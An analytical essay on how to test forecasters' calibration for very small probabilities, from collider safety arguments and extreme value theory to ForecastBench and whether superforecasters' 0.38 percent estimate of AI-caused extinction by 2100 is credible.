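The case for an error floor doesn't rest only on forecasters misreading questions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the idea to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had put the risk at 10 percent, the same possibility of error would hardly matter.

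Serious errors are common enough to make this a practical concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide the possible errors into three kinds, so that

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Their example of a failed model is the yield prediction for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory of the time did not include radioactivity.

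Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, physicists considered whether it could create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the Earth into similar matter. One analysis used the effects of cosmic rays to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

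The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The exact value of such a small number is almost irrelevant, because the safety argument itself could be flawed. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, and a flaw would leave even a 1 in 10 billion chance of disaster, the total risk is at least 10^−14.

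### How likely is the disaster if the argument is flawed?

An error in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. Ord and colleagues' conclusion depends on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and they acknowledge that nobody has much idea what value to give it. Suppose a person would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the risk would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flawed argument is 1 in 10,000, P(X | not A) has to be below about 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

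Their own example provides some evidence for a low value. After correcting the flaw in the earlier argument, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. Repairing the argument gave no reason to think the collider was dangerous. Many errors are like this, because a wrong number in one step may leave the conclusion intact.

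This weakens the argument for a floor without removing it. The report with a stated risk of one in a billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If only 1 flaw in 100 undermines the conclusion, and the chance of catastrophe when one does is only 1 in 1,000, the second term is one in 100 million, still ten times the stated risk. To make it smaller than the stated risk, P(X | not A) would have to be below one in a million, and that claim would need its own argument, which could also be flawed.

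Considering other models can also lower a probability. In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a roulette wheel is equally likely to be fair or to never land on red, so the chance of red falls from the fair wheel's 47 percent to 24 percent. But model error can raise a very small probability much more than it can lower it. Since P(X) is at least P(X | A) P(A), where A means the original model is correct, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error can lower the estimate by at most 0.1 percent of its value, but can raise it a thousandfold or more.

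It seems best to treat P(X | not A) as the probability one would give without the argument. For the space shuttle, that was about 1 in 25, the failure rate of earlier rockets. Even a 10 percent chance that NASA management's reasoning was wrong would then have raised the risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 250 per flight. For a lottery ticket, the probability without the argument is still very low, because someone who doubts the calculated 1 in 10 million chance can still see that millions of tickets produce only a few winners. A universal floor of 1 percent would imply 100,000 expected jackpot winners among 10 million tickets.

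The floor therefore has to vary with the subject and the quality of the evidence. Independent arguments can lower it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case used three arguments in sequence: black holes should evaporate, stable ones should keep their electric charge, and dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers still see. Their combined strength depends on how much physics they share, since one wrong theory could undermine more than one of them.

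### Extrapolating from measurements

Extreme value theory offers a better basis for going beyond the record when the events are extremes of a measured quantity. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold t follow approximately the same family of curves, called generalized Pareto distributions:

P(Y > t + x, given Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ, the extreme value index, describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).

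Suppose rain exceeds 30 millimetres on 1 percent of days, and σ is 10 millimetres. The formula gives the daily chance of more than 80 millimetres as 0.007 percent if ξ is 0, and 0.031 percent if ξ is 0.2. With 100 measured excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so both values could easily fit the same data. The uncertainty is still large, but the tester can estimate it from the sizes of the excesses and check the fitted curve by measuring its tail calibration.

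The theory assumes that the days come from a stable climate, unless the model allows for change. The analyst must also account for storms that last several days and set the threshold high enough for the approximation to work. Finally, the same curve must hold beyond the data, which it may not if the largest floods come from dam failures and the measured ones came from rain.

Yes/no forecasts usually lack this structure. A bank that came within an hour of failing and a bank that was never in danger both count as 0, so the outcomes contain no sizes from which to estimate a tail. The stated probabilities can't fill that gap, because they are judgements about different events rather than measurements of one quantity. No theorem links a person's errors at 10 percent to their errors at 0.1 percent, so the straight line in log-odds is only a convenient assumption.

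Some yes/no questions depend on a measured quantity. For example, if the question is whether a country's inflation will exceed 20 percent, an economist can fit a tail distribution to past inflation and compare the resulting probability with the forecast. Questions such as whether a treaty will collapse usually have no comparable data series to fit.

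## Designing a question set that can test small probabilities

Errors in forecasts of 10 percent are a poor guide to errors in forecasts of 0.1 percent, so a tester has to collect forecasts of 0.1 percent to measure them. That takes thousands of questions but yields only a handful of events, so a few careless choices about what to ask or count can change the result.

### The procedure

1. Define the class of events before seeing any forecasts. A tester who decides afterwards can drop a surprise as a freak case or add a famous failure. With ten expected events, moving two of them changes the result by a fifth.
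2. Write many questions that close within weeks or months, on subjects with few causes in common. Short deadlines bring in the answers before the forecaster's methods change. Unrelated subjects stop one recession or storm from settling most of the outcomes.
3. Fix the bins in advance on a ratio scale, such as 0.03 to 0.1 percent, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. A single bin from 0 to 1 percent would mix forecasts that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the highest ones would dominate its average.
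4. Take one forecast per question at a set time, such as 30 days before the deadline. This keeps easy late updates from filling the lowest bins.
5. Group the questions by forecast. Starting from the surprises and looking up who missed them recreates the forecaster's dilemma.
6. Publish the number of forecasts in each bin, the sum of their probabilities, the number of events and an interval. Without the counts, readers can't see how few events lie behind an average.

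Suppose a forecaster answers 15,000 independent questions with these results. The expected number of events is the sum of the stated probabilities, and the intervals treat each count as Poisson:

| Forecasts in the bin | Questions | Expected events | Observed events | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 1,000 | 17 | 18 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| 0.3% to 1% | 2,000 | 11 | 13 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
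| 0.1% to 0.3% | 4,000 | 6.8 | 11 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| 0.03% to 0.1% | 8,000 | 4.4 | 12 | 2.7 | 1.4 to 4.8 |

Only the lowest bin's interval excludes 1. An error floor of 0.1 percent would produce this pattern, since adding 0.1 percent to every forecast raises the expected numbers to about 18, 13, 11 and 12. A single bin for all 15,000 questions would give a ratio of 1.4 and hide the much larger error in the smallest forecasts. But with four bins, a calibrated forecaster has up to a 19 percent chance of failing in at least one, so the tester should say beforehand which bin matters most.

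Mistakes in settling the questions distort the results more here than in an ordinary tournament. If someone wrongly records a "yes" for 1 in 1,000 questions, events with a 0.1 percent chance will seem to happen 0.2 percent of the time. A second person should therefore check every "yes", which takes little time because there are so few. Missed events matter less, since overlooking one in ten lowers the observed frequency by only a tenth.

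The questions also have to be hard enough. Thousands of absurd questions, such as whether a particular private citizen will become president next month, would fill the low-probability bins without testing the forecaster's judgement. One remedy is to generate questions by a rule, such as asking whether a river's level, a share price or an airport's number of cancellations will exceed its highest weekly value of the past ten years next week. In a stable series, each such event has a chance of about 1 in 520, and the forecaster has to work out which records are more likely to be broken.

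### Thousands of forecasts from language models

Few people can make more than a few hundred careful forecasts a year, but a language model can make thousands in a day. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that uses this capacity. Every two weeks, an automated system draws 1,000 questions from nine sources: four prediction markets or forecasting sites, and five datasets on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Human participants answer only 200.

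Half of the 1,000 questions are about single events and half are about pairs of events. For a dataset question, the model gives eight forecasts, with deadlines from 7 days to 10 years. For a pair, it gives a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes. If the nine sources contribute equal numbers of questions, one round produces about 12,000 probabilities.

These 12,000 numbers cover only about 500 separate questions, and asking more models the same questions would add no new events. Following the procedure above would mean keeping one deadline per question, which leaves about 13,000 forecasts a year, many of which will be mid-range. A typical question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent.

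Questions about whether two events will both happen are a convenient source of small probabilities. Two unrelated events with a 5 percent chance each will both happen 0.25 percent of the time, but if their correlation is 0.3, both will happen 1.7 percent of the time. These paired questions therefore test whether a model's forecasts account for shared causes. They are a weaker test of judgement about single rare events, because a model that is calibrated at 5 percent and can multiply will do well on all the unrelated pairs.

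Using questions that have already resolved would produce a large set much faster, but a model's training data may include the outcomes. Suppose that, without this leakage, 20 events would occur among the questions a model gives low probabilities, when its forecasts imply only 10. If the training data leads the model to give high probabilities to half of those 20 events, only 10 remain among its low forecasts, and it looks perfectly calibrated. ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

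ForecastBench's scoring is less suitable for rare events. Until a market question resolves, the system scores a model by its distance from the crowd's latest forecast, so a model can score well by copying the crowd's overestimate of an unlikely event. If a model skips a market question, the system fills in the crowd's forecast. A test of small probabilities should exclude these filled-in forecasts, although the best models answer every question. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which barely changes when a probability near zero is wrong by a factor of ten. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the organisers moved in March 2026 to a "Brier Index" that runs from 0 to 100 percent, but changing the scale does not make these errors easier to detect. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison, adds that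 only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether the language models of 2025 and 2026 are calibrated below 1 percent. But Karger, Chen and colleagues publish the individual forecasts, so a researcher could sort them into bins by probability and count how many of the events in each bin happened.

### Why a good result does not carry over

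A forecaster who passes a test on one kind of question has shown calibration only on that kind. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined judgements from 1988 and 1997 about rare changes over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. This result concerns accuracy rather than calibration, but it gives a reason to doubt that skill at forecasting one sort of rare event extends to another.

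The need for quick answers also limits what a test can cover. Replying to criticism from Taleb and others, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions that resolve quickly. They added that assessing extreme risks was never its goal. A record of 30-day forecasts is good evidence mainly about forecasts of that length.

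Publishing the counts for each subject separately can expose the largest differences in calibration between subjects, though smaller ones would go unnoticed. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1 percent to 1,000 questions in each of ten subjects, and ten events happen in total, as expected. If the forecasts are equally good in every subject, there is less than a 2 percent chance that some subject has five or more of the ten events. If five of the ten were coups, that would therefore be a clear warning about the forecasts of coups.

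Language models add a further difficulty because each new version is in effect a new forecaster. If events forecast at 0.1 percent actually happen twice that often, detecting the error takes about 9,000 forecasts, and the model may no longer be in use by the time those questions resolve.

### Breaking a rare event into steps

A tester can also split a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For three steps A, B and C,

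P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Suppose that each year a dam has a 10 percent chance of a flood that reaches the spillway, a 10 percent chance that a gate then jams, and a 10 percent chance that the wall then fails. The yearly risk of failure is 0.1 percent, but each step has a probability of 10 percent, and 78 forecasts at 10 percent are enough to detect that events happen twice as often as forecast.

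Most of this apparent saving disappears when the later steps can be tested only after the earlier ones have happened. Observing 78 floods takes about 780 dam-years, and observing 78 floods with a jammed gate takes about 7,800, almost as many as a direct test. Testing a later step separately avoids this wait. Engineers can, for example, try the gates on dry days and collect hundreds of results in a month.

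That shortcut is also the method's most common source of error. If gates jam in 1 percent of dry-day trials but in 10 percent of floods, because floods carry debris, using the dry-day figure makes the final estimate ten times too low. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if the steps were independent makes the same mistake. Each probability could pass its own test even though the product was badly wrong. Errors can also compound. If three probabilities are each too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of eight.

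*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes diagrams of such chains, called conditional trees, partly so that forecasters reach very small numbers gradually and have to state the causes they assume. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study in which experts were asked to build these trees for AI risk. The purpose was to find informative questions, not to show that the product of the probabilities along a tree is calibrated. Like a fault tree, a conditional tree can also leave out whole routes to the event.

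### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an accident precursor programme since 1979. Its analysts review incidents at American reactors, such as the failure of a backup generator during a power cut, and estimate the chance that each incident would have led to core damage. An incident counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

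Suppose a risk model predicts an average of ten incidents of a certain kind in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a meltdown. The expected number of meltdowns is then only 0.01, so seeing none barely tests the model. But seeing 20 incidents in that time would be strong evidence against it, because if the model were correct, there would be 20 or more only 0.3 percent of the time.

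The incident count tests only the estimated frequency of incidents, not the chance that an incident leads to a meltdown. If that chance is 1 in 100 instead of the 1 in 1,000 the model assumes, the risk is ten times higher than the model implies, but the incident count would be the same. Analysts usually estimate that chance with fault trees, so the precursor estimates may omit the same causes of meltdown as the model being tested.

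The same idea works for ordinary forecasts that someone updates regularly. If a forecaster starts at p and every later forecast is calibrated, the chance that the forecast ever reaches a higher level c is at most p/c. Forecasts that start at 0.1 percent should therefore reach 10 percent in at most 1 case in 100. If they do so in 2 cases in 100, and the forecasts of 10 percent are calibrated, the starting forecasts were at least two times too low. Detecting this takes about 900 questions instead of 9,000. Staying within the limit doesn't show that the starting forecasts were high enough, because some events happen without warning, before the forecast reaches 10 percent.

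A question set needs to define near misses in advance, because people can read them as evidence of either danger or safety. Hot gas had partly eroded the rubber seals on several shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster. The seals had held on those flights, and Feynman complained that NASA officials treated this as evidence of a safety margin.

### Simulated worlds and checks for consistency

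A tester can estimate the true probability of an event in a computer simulation by running the simulation many times. If a disaster happens in 500 of a million runs, its chance is about 0.05 percent, with a standard error of about 4 percent of that value. A forecaster who has studied the rules and a few sample histories then states a probability, and the tester compares it with the simulated frequency without waiting for a disaster.

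Each forecast therefore provides far more information than a yes/no outcome. Even if forecasters are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, 50 different worlds are enough to estimate their average error in log-odds to within a factor of about two. But forecasters whose average error is zero can still be miscalibrated. If half the events they give a 0.1 percent chance really have a 1 percent chance and the other half have a 0.01 percent chance, these events will happen about five times as often as forecast.

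The main weakness of a simulation is that a forecaster who knows its rules has little risk of overlooking a cause, and that risk is a large part of what makes real rare events hard to forecast. Testers could reduce this weakness by leaving some causes out of the description. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasters to use simulations to practise on probabilities below 1 percent and to learn to tell systems that correct themselves from ones that can run out of control. They acknowledge that a century of research has found it hard to make training carry over, even between subjects that differ only superficially.

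*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) sets out a plan to test whether well-paid top forecasters' judgements of very small probabilities contradict each other, and whether those forecasters are accurate in simulated worlds. One reason for the plan was that some people argue for extreme caution. If forecasters can't tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, these people would treat every forecast of 0.000001 percent as 0.001 percent. A reader, Stan Pinsent, replied that people probably say 0.001 percent when they should say 0.000001 percent much more often than the reverse. Testing forecasters in simulated worlds could show whether he is right.

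Consistency is easier to test. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of an inconsistent forecaster who thinks a war within three years is less likely than a war in one of those years. But consistent forecasts can still be far from the truth. When probabilities are near zero, dividing them all by ten barely affects whether they add up, so a forecaster whose numbers are all ten times too low can pass a consistency test.

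The three also propose "reciprocal scoring", in which two teams of accurate forecasters predict each other's median answer. This gives feedback within days on questions that won't resolve for decades. Reciprocal scoring can't test calibration by itself, because two teams that both say 0.1 percent for events with a 1 percent chance would get perfect scores. The three warn that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions.

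Experimental results are still scarce. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger said he could not point to experimental evidence on how people should forecast in low-probability domains. He said the experiment led by Atanasov would recruit thousands of people to provide some. The team does not appear to have published the results by October 2026. Tetlock's *Vita* (2025), which lists articles due out in 2026, includes no such study, though it would not list a paper that Atanasov wrote without Tetlock.

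## Whether a forecaster's record supports an AI extinction estimate below one percent

Superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. They earned their reputation on questions that resolved soon and involved much larger probabilities. That record is a reason to listen to them, but it is almost no evidence of whether 0.38 percent is right or ten times too low.

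### The tournament and its estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised both in discussion with teammates. The institute offered prizes for good explanations. It could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring instead.

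The extinction question asked whether AI would wipe out humanity or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people. A separate question about catastrophe asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
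|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The two groups' estimates differ eightfold for extinction by 2100 and two-hundredfold for extinction by 2030. Estimates from outside the tournament vary even more. Those on Hadshar's list range from 0.0005 to 10 percent, both by 2120, although the definitions differ.

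Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the results, reports those same forecasts.

A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe here includes some outcomes short of extinction. The estimates show how widely informed people can disagree, but not what a typical expert or superforecaster believes.

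### What the superforecasters' record contains

The superforecasters earned their reputation in the IARPA tournament, which asked questions that would resolve soon, about events the organizers thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, gives the possible collapse of the Assad regime in 2013 as an example. It also gives an example of a question too easy to include, which is whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. The tournament therefore deliberately left out the questions most like one about extinction.

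The superforecasting programme performed very well on the questions that IARPA did ask. Its average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

Events to which superforecasters give a 0.4 percent chance might happen 0.4 percent of the time, or they could happen 4 percent of the time. Either rate is compatible with the same forecasters being perfectly calibrated between 10 and 90 percent, so a thousand more well-calibrated forecasts in that range would not favour one rate over the other.

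Forecasts of 0.4 percent would favour one or the other, but slowly. If a forecaster gives 0.4 percent to 20 independent events and none happens, the likelihood ratio is

(0.996/0.96)^20 = 2.1

in favour of the first hypothesis. A single event among the 20 would instead favour the second by about five to one. It would take 82 forecasts without an event to favour the first by 20 to 1. A test of that size is feasible, but the questions would have to be hard in the same way as the extinction question, with no close precedent and a disputed chain of causes. Eighty-two forecasts that quiet countries will not have coups would show something else.

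Waiting for the extinction question itself to resolve is even less informative. If humanity survives to 2100, the outcome favours 0.38 over 3 percent by

(1 − 0.0038)/(1 − 0.03) = 1.03.

Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible would then assign a 50.7 percent probability to the lower one. Survival to 2050 gives a ratio of 1.01. Even these ratios may overstate the evidence, because people can only observe outcomes in which someone survived. Extinction would favour the experts' figure by about eight to one, but few or no people would be left to score the forecasts, since the definition allows fewer than 5,000 survivors.

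### The case for partial transfer

None of this shows that the superforecasters' skill disappears outside the range in which IARPA tested it. They start from base rates, combine information from different sources and revise their forecasts in small steps as evidence arrives. These methods worked for regime changes, bond yields and naval clashes, so they can't depend on detailed knowledge of one field. They also protect against errors that are easy to make on a question about extinction, such as judging a story likely because it is vivid. If they help with events that have a 10 percent chance, they probably have some value at 1 percent too.

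The tournament provides some evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

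Defenders of the lower estimate can also point out that no group has a better record on this kind of question. AI experts have never shown that their 3 percent forecasts come true 3 percent of the time. Someone who ignores the superforecasters still needs another source for a probability, and most alternatives have been tested less.

This argument justifies giving the superforecasters weight, but an estimate below 1 percent needs more than that. Suppose someone can't tell which group is right and averages the two medians, with a weight w on the experts:

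0.38(1 − w) + 3w.

The weighted average passes 1 percent when w, the weight on the experts, is above 0.24. To stay below 1 percent, this person would have to trust the superforecasters more than three times as much as the experts, and equal accuracy on the resolved questions is no reason to do so. Adding a third view with a probability near zero would lower the average, but high estimates affect it much more than low ones. A view that puts the risk at 20 percent would add one percentage point with a weight of only 5 percent.

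The tournament's forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers may be a better-tested subgroup. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median estimate of 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI experts had 0.24 percent, both well below their groups' medians. But these subgroups had only 16 and 5 people. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts came from predicting each other, which Hadshar thinks may be because they have long known each other in a small community. Scores on this measure have correlated with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they also do for questions about 2100.

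### Taleb's objection and the reply

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade" for two main reasons. First, yes/no questions leave out the size of the damage, which for a pandemic or war has no practical upper limit. Taleb has made the same argument about calibration in general. Second, extreme value theory can estimate the tail risk of such events from their measured sizes, so they consider it wrong to use tournament judgements instead.

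The first reason is weaker for extinction than for pandemics. Whether humanity dies out is a yes/no question, and Taleb and colleagues say that yes/no probabilities can be estimated even when the average size of an event cannot. Their objection would apply more strongly to the tournament's catastrophe question, because "more than 10 percent of humanity" covers anything from 800 million to eight billion deaths.

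The second reason doesn't provide an estimate to replace the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Statisticians can fit a tail to centuries of pandemic death tolls, but there is no comparable record of disasters caused by advanced AI. Fitting a curve to industrial accidents or software failures instead would assume that the same process produces AI disasters. For risks that can spread and threaten everyone's survival, Taleb and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of no harm before going ahead. That rule is for making decisions without a reliable probability, so it can't be used to judge whether 0.38 percent is too low.

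In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues say that the two approaches complement each other. They describe forecasting skill with the receiver operating characteristic curve. In their illustration, which is only roughly based on tournament data, a superforecaster who catches half of all events raises a false alarm in 16 percent of cases without an event, compared with 31 percent for an ordinary forecaster who catches the same share. Better forecasters offer a better trade-off between catching events and raising false alarms, and policymakers can then decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid a disaster.

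The same illustration shows how much a small probability depends on the base rate. A superforecaster's alarm multiplies the odds of the event by 0.50/0.16, or about 3.1, and an ordinary forecaster's by 1.6. These are the chances of the event after an alarm:

| Base rate | After an ordinary forecaster's alarm | After a superforecaster's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.31% |
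| 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.031% |

If the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast after the alarm is wrong by about the same factor, however skilled the forecaster is. Forecasters can get a rough base rate for coups or bond defaults from history, but for extinction caused by AI they have to choose one themselves. The kind of skill shown in the illustration does little to correct a bad choice.

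Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody has tested where this happens, so their critics can't know that it happens before probabilities fall to 1 percent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already described forecasting tournaments as misaligned with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find.

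They also have a fair objection to precaution without probabilities. A strict precautionary rule would let anyone with a frightening enough story block any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and identifying those requires judging how likely the harm is. The objection shows that people need such probabilities, but it is no evidence that superforecasters can supply them accurately.

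### The missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against all such estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: with the frequency of similar events, a reliable model, or a good record of judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can use the accident records of similar drivers. No asteroid has caused a human extinction, but researchers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones should happen. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these contains information about whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

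In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to use such classes anyway. His estimates of the chance of extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. He sees this as a non-speculative case for concern. The highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Both tournament medians for 2100 lie well inside the range, so the reference classes don't show which is more accurate.

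On the third justification, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a good election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's success with elections would not convince anyone. The analogy is somewhat unfair to the superforecasters, who gave detailed reasons and claim that a dramatic event will probably not happen. But a record of correctly expecting nothing dramatic is easy to get, and it doesn't show that the chance of such an event is 0.38 percent.

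Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument uses two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always states that probability, and G does too, except that G says 1 percent whenever it is lower than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score than G. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks can't be detected.

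The conclusion is right for an ordinary tournament but too strong in general. The number of questions needed is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck on the mid-range ones outweighs the tiny difference between F and G. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true chance was below 1 percent. F would then need only about 80,000 questions, of which only the 800 or so with such small chances would matter. A test designed for small probabilities could therefore expose G, but it would still have to use events that recur, so the result might not apply to AI.

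Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because of how forecasts are scored. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is far too high, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the upper end of his or her range. But someone who thinks 0.001 percent and 1 percent are equally likely to be right has an overall probability of about 0.5 percent, and reporting that figure gives the best expected score, so the scoring rule does not bias the forecast.

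### What the resolved questions showed

The tournament's first resolved questions included four on which AI did better than most participants expected. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what happened:

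| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of language models was behind all four. If they amount to a single case, the ratio is only about 2.8, the typical ratio for one question. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor between about 2.8 and 65.

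These questions also stand out because their outcomes were surprising, and judging forecasters only on surprises recreates the forecaster's dilemma. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, which helps explain why the two groups tied overall.

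Individual participants did worse than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it beat only the no-change formula, and the evidence for that was weak. The institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the number of unlikely events on the list that did not happen. On such questions, the lowest forecast always scores best until one of the events happens. The no-change forecast for human extinction is zero, which will score perfectly as long as humans survive.

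The institute also measured the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, and all were close to zero. With about 170 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a strong link would probably have shown up. A weaker one could have been missed because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy imprecisely. If half of the variation in the accuracy scores came from luck, the measured correlation would be about 30 percent smaller than the real one.

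### Whether faster progress means a higher risk

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to raise their extinction estimate. AI presumably has to become much more capable before it could kill everyone, and if it gets there sooner than they expected, there is more time for extinction to happen by 2100. Their method may also be at fault. Starting from base rates and expecting little change works well in most of politics, but it will fail repeatedly for a technology that is improving quickly. If they reached their 0.38 percent extinction estimate the same way, it is probably too low as well.

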